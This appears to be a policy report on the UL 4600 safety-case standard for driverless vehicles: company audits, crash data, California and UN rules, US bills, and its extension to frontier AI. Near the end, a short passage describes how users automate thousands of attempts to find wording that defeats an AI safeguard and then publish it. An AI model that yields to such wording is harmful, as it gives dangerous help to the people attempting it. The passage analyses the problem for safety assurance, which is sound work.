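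Aurora says its teams collect evidence for each claim and the company assesses whether that evidence is sufficient. A board of senior leaders and executives can then approve, restrict or postpone the operation. In 2022, Aurora reported that a safety case for trucks with an operator behind the wheel had about 200 claims, and one for trucks without an operator had almost 500. The board gives safety staff a way to stop a launch, but its members also run the business, so it can't replace an independent assessor.

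Outside audits have become more common. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that the policies were followed. They compared the programme with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for systems and software assurance. The announcement does not mention UL 4600.

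Aurora's 2026 audit used UL 4600 as one of several yardsticks. Edge Case, the company where Koopman worked when he drafted the standard, spent three months reviewing the structure of Aurora's whole safety case and a sample of its claims. Edge Case chose the sample itself, which made it harder for Aurora to steer the reviewers towards its best evidence. It reported that the case was well structured, up to date and "substantively aligned with industry best practices". The announcement doesn't give the number of claims in the sample, list any weaknesses or declare conformance to UL 4600. Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports, but the connection weakens the audit as independent evidence.

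Gatik, which develops driverless delivery trucks, has come closest to making conformance to UL 4600 a public goal. In October 2024 it promised not to launch driverless operations until outside reviewers had examined its systems (Transport Topics, *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*). Its assessment plan includes "Safety Case conformity to UL4600" (Automated Warehouse, *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD*). TÜV SÜD has since validated Gatik's safety case evaluation and functional safety work, but under TÜV SÜD's own framework.

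None of these announcements includes a declaration that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600. A developer may have completed both assessments and kept the result private, as the standard permits. The public record therefore supports the claim that UL 4600 has influenced how companies write and review safety cases, but it doesn't show how many companies meet the standard's requirements.

### What crash data can show

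The crash record of driverless cars is easier to examine than their safety cases. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even minor incidents to the federal government, whereas the figures for human drivers come from crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' incident descriptions and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the crashes involving level 4 vehicles met, or might have met, that test.

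On this measure, Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The comparison depends on how the researchers interpreted the incident descriptions and on mileage figures that came partly from Waymo. It also includes many crashes that hurt nobody, so it doesn't establish the rate of fatal crashes. Even so, a difference this large is good evidence that the vehicles crash less often than human drivers where they operate.

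Waymo's sensors, software, test programme and choice of streets could all have contributed to its safety result, and the company had its own safety framework before UL 4600 existed, so the result is not evidence that the standard made its vehicles safer. The result for one company also can't be extended to other developers that cite the standard.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of UL 4600 on crashes. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes a large literature on how to structure and review safety cases in general, but very little on whether they improve safety. It notes that the same question applies to other safety activities. To measure the effect of UL 4600, a researcher would have to compare similar developers that do and don't conform, or follow one developer before and after it adopted the standard. Either study would require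 companies to disclose whether they conform and when they started.

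## Influence on vehicle regulation and on the assurance of other AI systems

UL 4600 is voluntary, but governments have started to require safety cases. A company now needs one to operate driverless vehicles in California. The United Nations has adopted regulations that include a safety case, and members of the US Congress have proposed laws that would require one. Researchers have also proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from UL 4600, because the defence, nuclear and aviation industries already used safety cases.

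### California's permit rules

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. It must also prepare a structured safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

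The manufacturer submits a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and its evidence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules and answers public comments, lists five areas that the evidence must address: malfunctions, shortfalls in the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV decided not to demand all the evidence because it could be highly technical and voluminous. The developer in the pedestrian example would therefore report its miss rate and describe its recordings but wouldn't automatically send them, so a reviewer might have to ask how many of the people in the recordings wore yellow.

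The DMV reviews the submission and may consult outside experts, who must keep it confidential. The agency must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury before it allows commercial operation. The law firm Covington notes that the rules don't define this phrase. Tesla asked how the DMV would evaluate safety cases, and the agency replied that it reviews each application individually. California has given the final decision to a public agency, but nobody outside the agency knows how much risk it will accept.

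| | UL 4600 | California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An independent assessor, who may work for the developer | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them |
| Layout of the case | The developer's choice | The developer's choice, if it addresses all 14 required elements |
| Topics that don't apply | The developer may omit most of them, often with a stated reason | The developer must justify each omission |
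| Minimum test mileage | None | 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles, 500,000 for heavy ones |
| Result of an inadequate case | The developer can't show conformance | The DMV can refuse a permit |

The California DMV encourages manufacturers to refer to benchmarks such as UL 4600 but doesn't mandate them. It gave this answer to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that had supported UL 4600 as a benchmark for safety cases. In the DMV's view, no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems, so manufacturers must explain which standards and methods they used. The DMV credits its own list of topics to the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group whose guidance TÜV SÜD used when it audited Waymo's programme.

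The consortium objected that the DMV was using "safety case" for a whole package of documents, whereas in frameworks such as UL 4600 the term means a structured argument supported by evidence. It suggested alternatives, including "Safety Case Submission Package". Waymo complained that descriptions and summaries don't amount to a true safety case, and preferred "core safety information documentation".

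Covington reports that the California DMV rejected the objection that its requirement went beyond UL 4600's definition, but the agency's response was more mixed. It clarified that a safety case is a structured argument supported by relevant evidence, yet kept using the term for a broader set of materials. The objection was fair, because the public could easily think the DMV has examined a complete safety case when it has read only a description.

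California's definition, like UL 4600's, calls for a structured argument. But UL 4600 lets the developer's safety case define acceptable risk, while California uses a test of "unreasonable risk", which is closer to the language of ISO 26262, and leaves the judgement to the DMV.

### Test miles, monitoring and updates in California

Several developers wanted the California DMV to rely more on the safety case. Aurora argued that a safety case was better evidence of readiness than mileage. Kodiak and Gatik, which develop driverless trucks, wanted it to replace a general restriction on driverless trucks on local roads where the speed limit is 25 mph or less. The DMV kept the mileage thresholds and the road restriction, although trucks may use these roads on direct routes between places such as depots and fuelling stations.

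The thresholds are far too low to measure rare, serious crashes. According to Covington, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before commercial deployment. If a safety case allows one serious event per 100 million miles, as in the earlier example, a fleet with ten times that rate would still have a 99% chance of completing 100,000 miles without one. The test miles are more useful for checking claims about common events, such as hard braking.

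During testing, manufacturers must report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. Waymo wanted to raise the deceleration threshold to 8 metres per second squared and change the other criteria, which it said could cut reports by more than 98%. The California DMV refused because the higher threshold would exclude many conflicts relevant to safety.

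Under UL 4600, if a developer claimed that its vehicles brake this hard no more than once per 10,000 miles, the same data would serve as a safety performance indicator for that claim. A regulator could use both California's uniform threshold, which makes it easier to compare companies, and UL 4600's method, which makes it easier to see which part of a company's argument has failed.

The DMV also dropped a proposal that would have required manufacturers to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change. Manufacturers had objected that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome. Under the final rules, they provide a description when they apply for a permit or when the DMV requests one. They need an amended permit for certain changes to what the vehicle can do or where it operates, but not for every software update. A company may therefore keep its safety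 case up to date, as UL 4600 expects, while the DMV holds an old description.

California has added some rules that companies must follow however good their crash record is. Local emergency officials can close an area to autonomous vehicles, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. These rules resemble the safety constraints that Koopman and Widen proposed in a paper after robotaxis obstructed fire engines. The power to close an area comes from AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, so the resemblance doesn't show that their paper influenced the law.

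### The United Nations regulations

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations adopted regulations for automated driving systems. The regulations combine a safety case, an audited safety management system and in-service monitoring. A safety management system is the set of responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control risk, such as rules about who can stop a launch and how staff report faults.

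UL 4600 covers similar topics but centres on the safety case, which includes the developer's evidence about safety culture, maintenance and operations. Separating the management system from the safety case could help an auditor notice a company that writes well-argued documents but ignores its mechanics' warnings. However, an auditor could also approve the management system without noticing that a claim about the vehicle depends on it. For example, a claim about pedestrian detection may hold only if mechanics clean the sensors every night.

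Monitoring vehicles in service serves a similar purpose to UL 4600's safety performance indicators, but a regulator can monitor crashes without knowing which claims in the safety case they contradict.

The similarities show a shared approach to safety but don't establish that the United Nations took it from UL 4600, because other industries were already using safety management systems, audits and safety cases before 2020.

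One obstacle to applying the regulations in the United States is that American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Before the vote, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, told the US road-safety regulator that safety-case requirements had to be compatible with this system. It wanted clear, objective requirements based on performance and called several of the new concepts overly vague. UL 4600 is open to a similar complaint, because assessors have to judge an argument rather than read off a test result.

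### Congress and the dispute over verification

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would require a manufacturer to have a safety case before selling an automated vehicle. A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12–11 in February 2026. By 17 June, the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on it, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders said they would keep working to include it in a larger transport bill.

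That larger bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), has its own provisions for driverless trucks and buses. Peters and colleagues report that a committee approved the bill by 62 to 2 in May. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard. Manufacturers would then have to show, through a documented safety case, that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver.

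This target is more definite than UL 4600's, but the department would still have to decide which drivers to compare against. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told California's regulators that the comparison should be with the safest human drivers rather than average or impaired ones. Koopman and Widen's objection to a single risk target also applies to this target.

Both bills share UL 4600's central idea, a documented argument for safety. However, the final laws and standards could require a safety case without adopting UL 4600's prompts or assessment rules.

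A truckers' association objects that the SELF DRIVE Act wouldn't require the government to verify the safety case. Supporters of the American system reply that self-certification has worked for other vehicle technology. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation counts self-certification among the system's strengths and argues that the system has adapted to new technology in the past. Supporters can also point out that an approval process takes time and that a government may lack the experts to run it.

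Self-certification is easier to defend when anyone can repeat the test. If a manufacturer certifies that a car brakes within a required distance, the government can buy the car and test it. A safety case contains judgements about rare hazards, software and company procedures, which an outsider can't check by driving the vehicle. If nobody in government reads the case before the vehicle is sold, a weak argument may go unnoticed until after a crash.

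The record of voluntary reports supports the truckers' concern. The federal regulator has encouraged manufacturers to publish safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it neither approves them nor comments on them. Covington says manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. A compulsory safety case might contain more detail, but a company would still have little reason to dwell on weaknesses if no regulator planned to read the case.

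Government review doesn't guarantee a sound safety case either, since Britain's Ministry of Defence helped prepare the flawed one for the Nimrod aircraft. A reviewer needs enough time and expertise to challenge the argument, and the power to stop the launch. Congress could reduce the burden by having the regulator check only a sample of claims, as Edge Case did for Aurora, provided the regulator chose the sample.

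### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models, as a form of self-regulation and a tool for governments. It argues that safety cases offer a flexible way to assess a technology whose capabilities and safeguards are changing quickly. It concludes that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases from their existing safety frameworks, but that safety cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

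Most of this approach could have developed without UL 4600, whose definition of a safety case comes from a British defence standard. A similar definition in an AI paper may derive from the same tradition.

UL 4600 had a more specific influence on work about updating frontier AI safety cases after deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls for research into when and how developers should make these updates. Later in 2024, Carmen Cârlan and others proposed a method in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* that links claims about a model to safety performance indicators, which they credit UL 4600 with recommending. Cârlan had also worked with Wagner on Edge Case Research's template for autonomous vehicles, so the approach reached frontier AI partly through someone who already used it for cars.

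Suppose a developer claims its model can't break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The developer's indicator for this claim is the number of successes in 50 simulated attacks, with a limit of 2. The model succeeds once. Six months later, outside programmers release a tool that helps the model plan long tasks. The developer repeats the test with the tool, and the model succeeds 9 times. The claim is now false even though the model hasn't changed, just as a robotaxi's safety case can fail when the company moves the car to a colder city. Because the indicator is linked to the claim, the developer can find every part of the safety case that relied on it.

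The borrowed method gives developers a way to notice that a safety argument has failed, but they still need a sound argument to start with. A published proposal isn't evidence that AI companies have adopted the method.

### What transfers poorly to general-purpose models

A robotaxi developer can limit the service to certain streets, speeds and weather, then test the car in those conditions. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable operational design domain. Different people may use the same model to get help with homework, write software or operate a computer, and they can connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer wrote the safety case. A robotaxi can stop if it meets heavy snow, but a model may have no reliable way to detect that a request is outside the uses its developer tested.

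Frontier AI also has no agreed list of hazards as detailed as the one in UL 4600, which was written with long experience of road crashes to draw on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that models' opaque inner workings and open-ended applications make it particularly difficult to predict whether and how the models will cause harm. A developer could copy the format of UL 4600's prompt elements, but experts would first have to agree on what to put in them.

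An average failure rate is also much less informative when people are looking for failures, although UL 4600 does make developers consider attacks and misuse. Pedestrians don't usually search for clothes that will make a car overlook them, but some users of AI models search for wording that will defeat a safeguard. If a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 independent attempts to get dangerous instructions, someone who automates 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then publish the successful wording, and other people may succeed on their first try.

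Harm from an AI model can also be harder to observe than harm from a vehicle. A robotaxi company can review its recordings and count the pedestrians its software missed. An AI company may never learn that someone used its model's answer to commit a crime weeks later. If the company has released the model for people to run on their own computers, it can't monitor most of the use. A safety performance indicator based on reported incidents could stay below its threshold because incidents went unreported.

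Some arguments for AI safety have no close equivalent in driving, such as the argument that a model is too weak to cause a particular kind of harm. This can be a good argument for an early model, but it fails once a later model is capable of causing that harm. The developer then has to show that the safeguards work or that the model won't try to cause harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that advanced capabilities could make it extremely difficult to produce an adequate case.

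Developers can recover some of UL 4600's precision by making narrower claims. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices can specify who has access, which files the model can read and what it can do with them. The company can also list the likely hazards, such as paying a false invoice, and measure how often they occur. That safety case wouldn't cover the same model in a public chatbot, so the company would need a separate argument for each substantially different use.
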